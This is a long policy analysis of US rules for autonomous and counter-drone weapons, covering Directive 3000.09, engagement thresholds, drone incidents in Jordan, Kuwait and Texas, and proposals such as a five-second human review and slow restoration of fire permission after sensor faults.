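A small change in a setting can matter more than a new algorithm. In the earlier example, the minimum target speed for a ship's gun drops from 100 metres a second to 40 so that it can stop drones. If nine of every ten tracks above the old limit are missiles and one is a friendly jet, 90% of the tracks that meet the limit are hostile. If the change adds ten drones and twenty friendly helicopters for every ten of those tracks, the hostile share falls to 48%. The directive probably requires neither a senior review nor a new test if the software already allows that setting.

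Officials could deal with this by approving a range for each setting as well as the system itself. The approval would not cover values outside that range. Exempt weapons do not go through senior approval, so the service would have to write the range into its own test documents and operating limits.

The rules on retesting are broader than those on review. After the first operational tests, any further change to the system must undergo suitable testing to make sure critical safety features still work. DOT&E decides how much additional testing a new operating state needs. For counter-drone weapons, a September 2026 memorandum bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

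The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing. This is useful because a threshold can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. Patriot's missile criteria were riskier when many coalition jets were flying, and Gettysburg's crew could rely less on a missing IFF reply once the equipment began to fail. But the directive doesn't specify how large a change must be before someone has to act.

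### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The design of all these weapons, exempt or not, must let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Research Service explains that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. A separate note by the Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that the phrase does not mean there is a human in the loop, selecting each target.

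A captain could therefore satisfy the requirement without ordering any particular shot, by studying the traffic around the ship, switching on a rule for engaging fast missiles and supervising the result. Leaving the same rule running in a busy air corridor might not satisfy it. The directive sets no minimum amount of time, information or attention that would separate the two cases.

There is a good argument for this flexibility. If every shot needed a person's approval, a ship might have no last defence against a missile that arrives in a few seconds. But a rule loose enough for that missile would be too loose for a planned attack on a building. Flexibility lets an official ask for more human judgment when there is more time and when people may be inside the target.

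Critics object that the directive's standard sets no minimum, so it is hard to fail. Two officials could examine the same launcher and reach opposite conclusions without either misapplying the directive. Campaigners want "meaningful human control" instead, but that phrase also needs a definition before anyone can test a weapon against it.

The disagreement has also affected suppliers. According to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, the AI company Anthropic insisted that people make the final decision to use force because the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not contain that limit. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic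 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Some of the directive's other requirements are easier to check than "appropriate". The displays must show which actions the operator has to take, which ones the system will take, and the system's status. In Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown, the tactical director did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. An inspector could test for this lapse by stopping an exercise and asking the crew what will happen if a launcher becomes ready.

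The directive's definitions may also need work. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right, because the directive covers only weapon systems. In air defence, a program that identifies tracks and passes them to a separate launcher could shape every engagement, but its makers could argue that only the launcher is a weapon.

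### What Congress must be told

Congress has added three reporting duties since 2023.

| What must be reported | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the directive | Within 30 days | What changed and why |
| Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 | A comprehensive report |
| A waiver of the senior review | Within 30 days of the waiver | The reason, the system covered and how long the waiver should last |

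The newest requirement, dating from December 2025, is the duty to report waivers. Under *10 USC 130g* (2025), the notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the duty also applies to any directive that replaces the present one. But the notice can arrive a month after the deputy secretary grants the waiver, by which time the weapon may already be in use.

None of these duties specifically requires the Pentagon to report that it has found a weapon exempt or that someone has changed the weapon's threshold. The annual report might cover exempt defences, depending on what the Pentagon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service contrasts such weapons with human-supervised ones, whereas the directive treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon followed the Congressional Research Service's narrower usage, its report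 could leave out Phalanx and every similar system.

The public may not learn what the committees are told. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how often officials have approved, refused or exempted a system.

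### New doctrine and an overdue update

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the unclassified but unpublished document and found a new chapter that describes an expected move from systems in which people start an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

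The first of these ideas is old in air defence, where Patriot and Phalanx have been able to start engagements under human supervision for decades. Applying it to targeting in general would be new, and there the targets may be people or buildings and there is often more time. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. The doctrine describes a possible future and does not replace the approvals the directive requires.

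A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe how the Pentagon currently uses AI, but the directive does not require it. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Phalanx's automatic mode, unless the official did not count its software as AI or its shots as critical decisions.

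Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems deliberately and that those systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It never mentions human judgment, so it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep or remove the directive's central phrase on the subject.

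Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable a week later. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including cases caused by an AI system's recommendation. He also suggested that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally or local civilians so that the host country would expel American forces or close its airspace to them. If he is right, the harm assigned to a false engagement in the cost rule should include the loss of a base, which would justify a stricter threshold than direct casualties alone.

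A yearly review has some merit, since more than ten years passed between the first directive and the 2023 version, but it could also make approvals harder to trace. If the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon changes every year, an auditor will need to know which edition applied when officials approved a system, and whether they checked the system again afterwards.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive seems to have become public, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. This is not certain, because the Pentagon approved the April doctrine without announcing it and could have done the same with a revised directive. If it did, it still had to tell the defence committees within 30 days.

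The Pentagon is reorganising the offices that buy and use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would have a reason to pass the weapons it wants to field, so the directive's requirement that DOT&E evaluate weapons under its oversight would matter more, if the update keeps it.

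## Approval of counter-drone weapons in the United States

Directive 3000.09 will often exempt a base's counter-drone gun from senior review, so the main checks before a crew receives it are the ordinary safety, legal and technical approvals. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to speed up these approvals for counter-drone weapons. Seven months earlier in Texas, government lasers had fired at what was apparently a party balloon and shot down a government drone.

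Most of the evidence that air defenders rely on is weaker for small drones, which usually carry no military transponder and can look like birds on radar. The same commercial model may carry a hobbyist's camera or an explosive. At a desert trial in Arizona, a US Northern Command spokeswoman said that by the time a person sees a drone, it might be too late to act (Vincent, 2026, *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*). A drone flying at 15 metres a second and first seen 300 metres away arrives in 20 seconds.

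Hostile drones are also rare inside the United States. Suppose 1 unauthorised drone in 1,000 is hostile, and a sensor again flags 95% of hostile objects and 2% of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged drone is hostile is then just under 0.05. If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false engagement, the engagement threshold is 0.1, so the crew should hold fire.

The harm from a false engagement depends more on the weapon than on the target. Destroying a balloon does almost no harm, but a laser beam that misses continues into the sky, and jamming can disrupt the GPS and radios of passing airliners. Brigadier General Matt Ross leads Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), the Pentagon-led body that coordinates counter-drone work. He said in the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* that some battlefield options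 were not suited to the homeland.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The United States blamed Iranian-backed militants. The next day, two anonymous officials said the defenders may have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base, and so made no effort to shoot it down (Baldor and Madhani, 2024).

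That account became less plausible about a week later, when an official described the military's initial assessment in The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. The assessment suggested that the drone had flown too low for the defenders to detect, and that the base had no weapon able to shoot it down anyway.

The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, doesn't quite fit either version. At about 5:31 a.m. the radar did show an unknown object approaching from the south, but the watch team and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the object, and the explosion came four minutes later. Members of the team told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The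 American drone therefore probably contributed by distracting the crew, who do not seem to have confused the two aircraft.

People were the main cause of this missed threat, and no weapon was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The base had only electronic systems for disabling drones or pushing them off course. Four months earlier, Army headquarters for the region had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. It also refused to provide a better radar.

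The crew could still have told people to take cover, which requires much weaker evidence than firing. If a missed attack is a thousand times as bad as waking the base for nothing, the alarm is worth sounding when the probability of an attack is above about 0.001. The probability was surely higher than that when an unknown object was heading for the base 90 minutes after a warning of a drone attack. But an enlisted soldier was in charge of the night shift, and investigators found that the crew did not feel "fully empowered" to make important decisions. The Army later cut the night shift from twelve hours to eight and sent more leaders to the base.

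### Who may act against a drone at home

Inside the United States, a commander needs legal authority as well as evidence. Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon act against drones that threaten facilities and assets it has designated as covered. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice have separate powers. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that in May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the armed services kept different lists of covered facilities and assets. Commanders whose bases appeared on only one list could not be sure they had authority to act.

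Section 130i has long required the Pentagon to coordinate with the transportation secretary and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before using its counter-drone power in ways that might affect aviation safety. The military must also formally notify the FAA whenever it takes counter-drone action in American airspace, according to the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Notifying the FAA does not require getting its consent, and if the military goes ahead over the agency's objections, the FAA's strongest remaining tool is to close the airspace.

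Hegseth changed the rules for firing in December 2025 by replacing about ten older memoranda with a single policy. The Department of War's *Fact Sheet* explains that commanders may now act beyond the fence line and that unauthorised surveillance counts as a threat. Commanders judge each case by the "totality of circumstances". The department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria", to give them more freedom.

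*DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* (Smith, 2026) reports that commanders had 60 days to write local procedures. The same drone may therefore meet the threshold at one base and not at another. Local rules make sense because an airfield and a remote barracks have different traffic. But an auditor needs each base's procedures to check its shots, and if those procedures are as open-ended as the national policy, few shots will clearly break them.

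Including surveillance also changes how the cost rule applies. A camera over a base usually does far less harm than a bomb, so *M* is smaller, and using a weapon that could endanger an aircraft should require stronger evidence. The published summary does not make this distinction, but commanders could add it to their own procedures.

### The two laser incidents in Texas

| | Near El Paso | Fort Hancock |
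|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | About 9 February | 25 or 26 February; reports differ |
| Who fired | US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), with an Army laser | The US military |
| Authority | The Pentagon let CBP use the laser | The military's own counter-drone powers |
| Target | A supposed cartel drone, apparently a party balloon | A CBP drone |
| FAA response | Closed the airspace for ten days, then reopened it within hours | Closed more airspace around Fort Hancock |

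The reports describe decisions by agencies and officials. They do not give the laser's operating mode in either case, and none suggests that a laser fired by itself.

Bloomberg Government's *El Paso Shutdown Puts Focus on Army’s Struggle to Counter Drones* (2026) identifies the first laser as a LOCUST, which the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, had used from a site in New Mexico. An official told NPR (2026) that CBP had shot down what it believed was a cartel drone, but that the object now appeared to have been a mylar balloon. The Associated Press later reported that the laser had hit nothing. Neither report describes a confirmed hit on a drone, although Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had announced that "The threat has been neutralized".

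Agencies knew about the safety question beforehand. The FAA and the Pentagon planned to discuss the laser's risk to air traffic on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without FAA approval, according to officials cited by DW. The online encyclopedia entry *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures* cites a newspaper's finding that a senior FAA lawyer had repeatedly warned the Pentagon and CBP that the FAA would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated tests stopped. If that is right, the agencies were in contact but had not settled their disagreement when the laser was fired. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) also describes an interagency clash.

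The closure led to flight cancellations in a city of nearly 700,000 people. Most of the harm from shooting at a balloon therefore came from the danger of the laser and the FAA's reaction to it. A threshold based only on the target's value would not have accounted for either.

Soldiers at Fort Hancock mistook a friendly drone for a threat. This error differed from the one at Tower 22, where a friendly drone had drawn attention away from a hostile one. The Pentagon's statement, quoted in *Pentagon Used Laser to Mistakenly Take Down CBP Drone* (Quesada, 2026), described a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas. The public accounts do not explain what made it seem threatening, or whether CBP had told the military about the flight. A shared schedule of government flights would have helped at Fort Hancock.

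Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate the incidents jointly, according to Reuters (2026). No findings seem to have become public by early December 2026.

In November five departments signed an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone technology. According to their press release, described in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026), the FAA will "quickly" assess the risks of proposed systems, recommend ways to reduce them, and restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. This should make it harder to deploy a laser near an airport before the FAA has examined it. It is less clear that the agreement would prevent another mistake like the one at Fort Hancock, where soldiers misjudged a particular drone. The departments have not published the agreement, and an FAA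 official quoted in *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* (Vincent, 2026) said that anyone who wanted the text would have to file a freedom of information request.

Hegseth argued in the announcement that the military had shown on the southern border that lasers could operate "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". No one reported an injury from either incident, but an airspace closure and a lost government drone are poor evidence for his claim.

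### The memorandum of September 2026

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September covers the steps between buying a counter-drone weapon and letting a unit use it. ExecutiveGov and the official release describe its main requirements as follows.

| Step | New requirement |
|---|---|
| Weighing a request | Commanders consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon |
| Refusing a request | The refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to JIATF-401 |
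| Leaving a request unanswered | After 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office |
| Safety review | A service may not repeat one for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk |
| Legal review | Reviewers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information |
| Incomplete paperwork | Officials issue interim, conditional or time-limited approval if tests indicate low or manageable risk |

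A corrected copy followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the changes concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. Completed legal reviews now go through JIATF-401's legal adviser. Officials must record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

The memorandum does not change when anyone may fire. Existing rules on operational use still apply, including those under section 130i, according to the Pentagon's release as reproduced by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. A base that receives a laser in three weeks instead of six months must still follow the December 2025 policy and its own procedures.

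Fielding weapons faster can produce more false engagements even if the threshold stays the same. If each base fires at one harmless object a year, equipping 100 bases instead of 10 raises the annual total from 10 to 100. Better protection may justify that increase, but an official who approves weapons one base at a time is unlikely to see it.

The rule on repeated safety reviews is probably the easiest to defend, because the Army learns little by repeating thorough Air Force tests on the same jammer. But the argument depends on what counts as the same use, since a laser that is safe in an empty desert may be dangerous beside an airport. JIATF-401's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, said that what works in Alaska may not work in Arizona. Reuse also spreads mistakes, because a flaw in one review affects every base that relies on it.

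The ten-day limit on legal review is harder to judge. Ten days may be plenty for a net or a shotgun, but a system that identifies and attacks drones by itself raises more difficult questions, such as whether it can tell a drone from a small crewed aircraft. The ten days start only when reviewers have the information they need, which lets lawyers ask for missing test data but also allows a reluctant reviewer to delay.

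### When only a refusal needs reasons

Officials can be blamed for an accident if they approve an unsafe weapon, but they seldom face consequences for refusing a safe one, because few people notice when a better-equipped base would have stopped an attack. Officials may therefore refuse too often, and the memorandum is meant to correct this by making refusal more burdensome for them.

Suppose, for example, that an official rates how bad each outcome would be for her personally. She rates approving a weapon that later causes a serious accident as 100, and refusing a weapon as zero. She will refuse whenever she sees any real chance of an accident, however useful the weapon is. If she must now write an explanation for refusing and defend it to JIATF-401, and she rates that work as 5, she will approve any weapon with less than a 5% chance of a serious accident.

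The new rule moves her away from automatic refusal, which may well be an improvement. But the 5% limit is based on the burden of the paperwork rather than the number of hostile drones near the base, so she would apply the same limit in a quiet suburb and on a dangerous border.

The case for shortening a review depends on the harm that the delay might cause. Suppose that skipping part of a three-month review leaves a 2% chance of a serious accident, and that an accident and a successful drone attack would be equally bad. The full review is worth waiting for at a base with a 0.1% chance of an attack that the weapon would stop during those three months, but if that chance is 10%, waiting is five times as dangerous as skipping part of the review. Ross made a similar point in November, when he warned that it was easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat" and told buyers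 to ask first what their threat was.

Approvals still require safety and legal reviews, which leave some record. But in the published descriptions, officials must sign an explanation and send it to JIATF-401 only when they refuse approval. The task force will therefore find it easier to spot officials who are too cautious than officials who approve too much. After an accident, investigators might find the test data but no explanation of why someone thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

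If the official had to write equally long explanations for approvals and refusals, the extra work would no longer favor either decision, and she would go back to refusing. I think a short form used for both would work better. Whichever way she decided, she would estimate the chance of an attack during the delay and the chance of an accident. A superior could then overrule a bad approval or a bad refusal.

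### The case for speed

The argument for faster approval is that people on a base can be killed while a defensive weapon awaits approval. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Scher told Vincent (2026) that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The memorandum aims to shorten one technical approval, for connecting tested systems to military networks, from months to days or weeks. Drone designs can change within months, so a weapon that passes a long review may arrive after the drones it was built to stop are no longer used.

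On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report described in the Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes earlier, after an "all clear".

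IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the soldiers' unit had asked for more drone protection in the week before the Iranian drone strike that killed them, and never received it. The Army's report concludes that every base in Kuwait had layered defences. However, a wounded officer alleges in a complaint that the command post had "no dedicated protection" against these drones, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

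Neither attack shows that slow approval led to deaths. Tower 22 lacked a system because the only one available was needed elsewhere, and the accounts of Port Shuaiba don't explain why the extra protection failed to arrive. Faster legal reviews would not have increased the number of launchers. Both cases do show that a base without a working defence can miss a threat whatever its engagement threshold is. The memorandum should help where the cause is a shortage of approved weapons.

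Interim approval is a sensible compromise as long as it ends. For example, a base could use a jammer for 60 days, within agreed hours and areas, while testers finish their work. But once a unit depends on a weapon, withdrawing the weapon counts as a risk of inaction, and officials will be tempted to keep extending the approval. The published summaries give no maximum length for interim approvals.

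### A person launched the interceptor tested for Ukraine

Defenders in Ukraine have a different problem, because a drone flying towards a city during a raid is very likely to be hostile. In late September 2026 the Dutch company Intelic tested an automated interceptor system of the kind it wants to supply there. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Reuters, reports that radar detected a simulated enemy drone. Intelic's software combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras and classified the target as hostile, and a reconnaissance drone then confirmed this by image recognition. A person made the final decision to launch the interceptor, and AI guided it to the target.

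The launch was therefore semi-automatic, although Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the whole process could be autonomous. He pointed to jet-powered drones, which may leave a soldier only a few seconds to decide. One of his engineers gave a different reason, that people in Ukraine can take several minutes to pass messages between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 9 kilometres in three minutes. If the delay comes mostly from passing messages, software can remove most of it and still leave a person ten seconds to approve the launch.

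But ten seconds may not be enough to judge the target. A camera is a useful check on the radar because a bird or balloon that resembles a drone on radar looks different in a picture. During the test, engineers watched a single interface that showed the radar detections, the AI's confirmation of the target and the interceptor drones' activity. If the person approving a launch relies only on the AI's confirmation, automation bias makes approval likely. The report of a successful interception doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and measuring one would require tests with friendly drones, birds and civil aircraft.

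In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, the Romanian military academics Grigoraș and Mușat propose dividing the work the other way round. People would identify a drone with AI's help, and once a person had confirmed that it was hostile, the system would choose a weapon and intercept it. They claim that this would remove human error from the second stage. That is too optimistic, because people write the software and a friendly aircraft can fly into the line of fire after the identification.

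Their division puts a person at the step where the Fort Hancock mistake occurred, provided that the person has evidence independent of the software. It might fail in a mass raid, when there may not be enough time to identify each drone separately. It seems the better choice over an American base, where the more common problem is one doubtful object at a time.

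## Limits proposed in 2026 on automatic fire

One American proposal of 2026 would set a legal minimum of five seconds for reviewing a machine's shot, although a soldier may not be able to judge a drone from a picture even in ten. A second proposal covers when a weapon regains permission to fire after its sensors have failed. Governments also discussed limits on autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva. None of this appears to have become binding law by early December 2026.

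### Five seconds before the shot

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision between an autonomous weapon's recommendation and its use of lethal force. Semi-automatic mode would become the legal default, and anyone who wanted a weapon to fire without an operator's order would have to justify it. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress.

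In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the minimum would cover decisions to fire on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time allows. It would exempt weapons that stop incoming munitions, including guns that shoot down mortar bombs and active protection systems such as Trophy, which destroy a rocket or anti-tank missile just before it hits a vehicle. Phalanx and Iron Dome would therefore be exempt in their main roles.

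Some exclusion of this kind is unavoidable. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres during a five-second wait, which is most of the roughly two-kilometre range of a gun like Goalkeeper. But an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second and first tracked 40 kilometres away takes 160 seconds to arrive, so the same wait uses only 3% of that time.

The difficulty is that the exclusion depends on what the computer or the crew believes the track to be.

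| False engagement | What the system or crew took the track for | Would the minimum apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, Vincennes, 1988 | Fighter | Yes |
| Tornado, Patriot, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | No |
| Hornet, Patriot, 2003 | Missile | No |
| Machine-gun fire, Iron Dome, 2018 | Rocket | No |
| Super Hornets, Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles | No |

Even on the Vincennes, the five-second minimum would have changed nothing, because the captain already had more time than that. A rule that excluded targets from automatic fire based on the time left, whatever their label, would catch more mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, by the British inquiry's estimate, and a pause before firing might have saved the jet even if the operator had done nothing during it.

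### What a person can judge in that time

The group bases its lower limit on studies of drivers who resume control of an automated car. It says that drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Five seconds is midway between the two. The group bases its upper limit on combat identification research, in which people did significantly worse when position updates were about ten seconds late.

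Studies of drivers and studies of late updates apply only loosely to air defenders. A driver sees the road directly and usually has years of practice, while a missile crew sees a symbol and has to decide whether it is right. The research on late updates concerns old data, so it is a poor guide to how long someone should think while the display stays current.

Suppose an operator needs one second to notice an alert, two to read the track's speed, altitude and heading, and one to decide. Five seconds is enough to reject a supposed sea-skimming missile that is climbing through 12,000 feet. She can't ask a nearby ship whether its jets are landing if that takes another ten seconds. On Gettysburg, much of the evidence that the tracks were friendly was not on the captain's display, so studying the display for five seconds would probably have led to the same order.

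Americans for Responsible Innovation presents five seconds as a minimum decision time that commanders can raise. It concedes that five seconds would not have fixed the Tornado crew's problem, and it argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot work through a recommendation and override it. Israel's air defences have come close to a real test of the five-second figure. Their head said in 2018 that his forces had five seconds to decide, and they fired at machine-gun bullets.

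The five-second minimum has one advantage over the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment": an inspector can check it with two timestamps. But the timestamps show only that time passed, and an operator with a strong automation bias may spend all five seconds waiting to approve. The group also acknowledges that a rival whose weapons fire immediately would gain an advantage.

The proposal is least clear about raids. Suppose twenty tracks arrive together and the system recommends firing at all of them. If the clocks for all the tracks run at the same time, the system may fire at all twenty after five seconds, which gives a single operator a quarter of a second per track. If she instead reviews them one at a time for five seconds each, she finishes the last one after 100 seconds, in which time a missile at 300 metres a second travels 30 kilometres.

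If an operator has 30 seconds to decide and must spend five on each track, she can review six of twenty. If all twenty are real threats and the system holds fire on the tracks she has not reviewed, fourteen threats go unengaged. Four operators could review all twenty. She could also approve the raid as a group, which is sensible if twenty drones are flying in formation from enemy territory but dangerous if a friendly aircraft is flying home among them. A statute would therefore have to state whether the five seconds apply to each track and each reviewer. Otherwise commanders will probably rely on the waiver, which they would have to sign before the raid, when they know least about it.

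### Certification before the contract

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants suppliers to show that an AI system meets standards of privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The supplier would record the results in a standard document called a model card. The card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and the uses for which it should not be fielded.

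The group reasons that a crew can't fix a bad design by watching the system carefully. Its example is Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone and satellite pictures. Maven's training data came mainly from Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until the programme added satellite images from there. A system trained on data from the wrong place gives confident but wrong answers, and the operator sees no warning.

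A card like this might have helped in 2003, when testers already knew that Patriot misclassified some tracks. A line warning that a jet descending near the battery can look like an anti-radiation missile would have been useful to a commander near an airfield. However, the group proposes the card for AI systems, and it describes Patriot and Aegis as older software built from fixed if-then rules. Those two systems' errors are a good reason to require the card for any software that identifies targets.

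The other weakness is that the card is due before contract award, when there may be only a prototype and the engagement threshold may not exist yet. A card written then could not have included Gettysburg's IFF fault or the speed limits a crew would later choose. The card would be more useful if the service had to update it before fielding and after each fault, although it would then be more a record of the weapon's whole life than a condition of sale. Small companies may also struggle to pay for the tests before they have won any work.

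### Why permission should return slowly

A certified system can still lose its data link or have its radar jammed. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, asks what should happen when the signal comes back. Most rules on autonomy cover when a weapon must stop. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, one good reading restores full permission to fire.

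Oktenli wants the software to withdraw permission at once and restore it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, a second source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. The test for restoring permission is stricter because a single clean reading after thirty seconds of corrupted data is weak evidence that the fault has gone, and because an enemy can create that reading on purpose. Short bursts of jamming take fewer resources than continuous jamming and are harder to locate. If permission returns in every gap between bursts, the enemy can influence when the weapon may fire.

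Engineers use the term "hysteresis" for setting separate limits for switching a system on and off. A thermostat uses it to keep a heater from repeatedly switching on and off around one temperature. Without it, a weapon may keep gaining and losing permission to fire, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

He gives no numbers, so this example is invented. Track quality runs from 0 to 1. Under a single cut-off, the system may fire whenever quality is at least 0.7. Under the slow-return rule, the system also loses permission to fire below 0.7, but regains it only after quality has stayed above 0.9 for ten seconds.

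| Seconds | Track quality | Single cut-off | Slow return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.95 | May fire | May fire |
| 10–14 | 0.60 | No | No |
| 14–17 | 0.75 | May fire | No |
| 17–20 | 0.65 | No | No |
| 20–24 | 0.92 | May fire | No, above 0.9 for only four seconds |
| 24–28 | 0.68 | No | No |
| 28–33 | 0.80 | May fire | No |
| 33–43 | 0.95 | May fire | No, still counting to ten |
| 43–60 | 0.95 | May fire | May fire |

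The single cut-off allows fire for 49 of the 60 seconds and switches between allowing and forbidding it six times, while slow return allows fire for 27 seconds and switches twice. Raising the single cut-off to 0.9 would not stop the repeated switching, because permission would still return for four seconds after the twentieth second.

The drawback is missed threats. Suppose 60 real threats approach during such minutes, and the last moments at which they can be stopped are spread evenly across the minute.

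| Decision window | Missed with single cut-off | Missed with slow return |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 11 | 33 |
| 10 seconds | 0 | 23 |
| 30 seconds | 0 | 3 |

The single cut-off never blocks automatic fire for more than four seconds at a time, so the system always has some time when it may fire on a threat with a ten-second window. Slow return blocks automatic fire for 33 seconds, and many threats appear and pass in that time.

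Whether slow return is better than the single cut-off depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that in 100 such minutes the single cut-off produces five false engagements and slow return prevents them all. If a real threat with a ten-second window arrives in two of those minutes, slow return misses about 0.8 more threats, so it is the better rule unless a missed threat is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false engagement. If threats arrive in 50 of the minutes, it misses about 19 more and is better only if a missed threat is at most about a quarter as bad as a false engagement. If a missed threat is nine times as bad, as in earlier examples, a ten-second hold would be slightly too long even when threats arrive in only two of the minutes.

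This supports Oktenli's own caution that a short-range defence facing a saturation attack needs a different rule from a weapon searching for targets near civilians. He is less convincing on air defence when he answers the objection that an enemy could stay safe by jamming constantly. He replies that a weapon which loses permission to fire can still track, move and pass on data, and that it should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. That keeps a drone useful, but it does not protect a ship whose gun can only track an incoming missile.

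An enemy can also exploit a slow return to automatic fire. In the invented example, a one-second burst of jamming every ten seconds would keep resetting the count, and the system would never regain permission to fire automatically. Under the single cut-off, the same bursts would block automatic fire for only a tenth of the time. The best remedy is probably to withdraw only automatic fire and let the crew order shots in semi-automatic mode, although they would be working from the same damaged track.

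Two other parts of Oktenli's proposal seem useful regardless of the numbers. He would tie a restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if the track, the software version or the sensor data changes before the shot. He would also have testers attack the recovery rule and plot what the weapon may do from moment to moment, which US test procedures do not yet require as a standard measurement. The loss of the Hornet in 2003 shows why these measures would be useful. By Hawley's account, making a launcher ready restored automatic fire in full, with no fresh check of the track.

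### What the Geneva text asks of a defensive system

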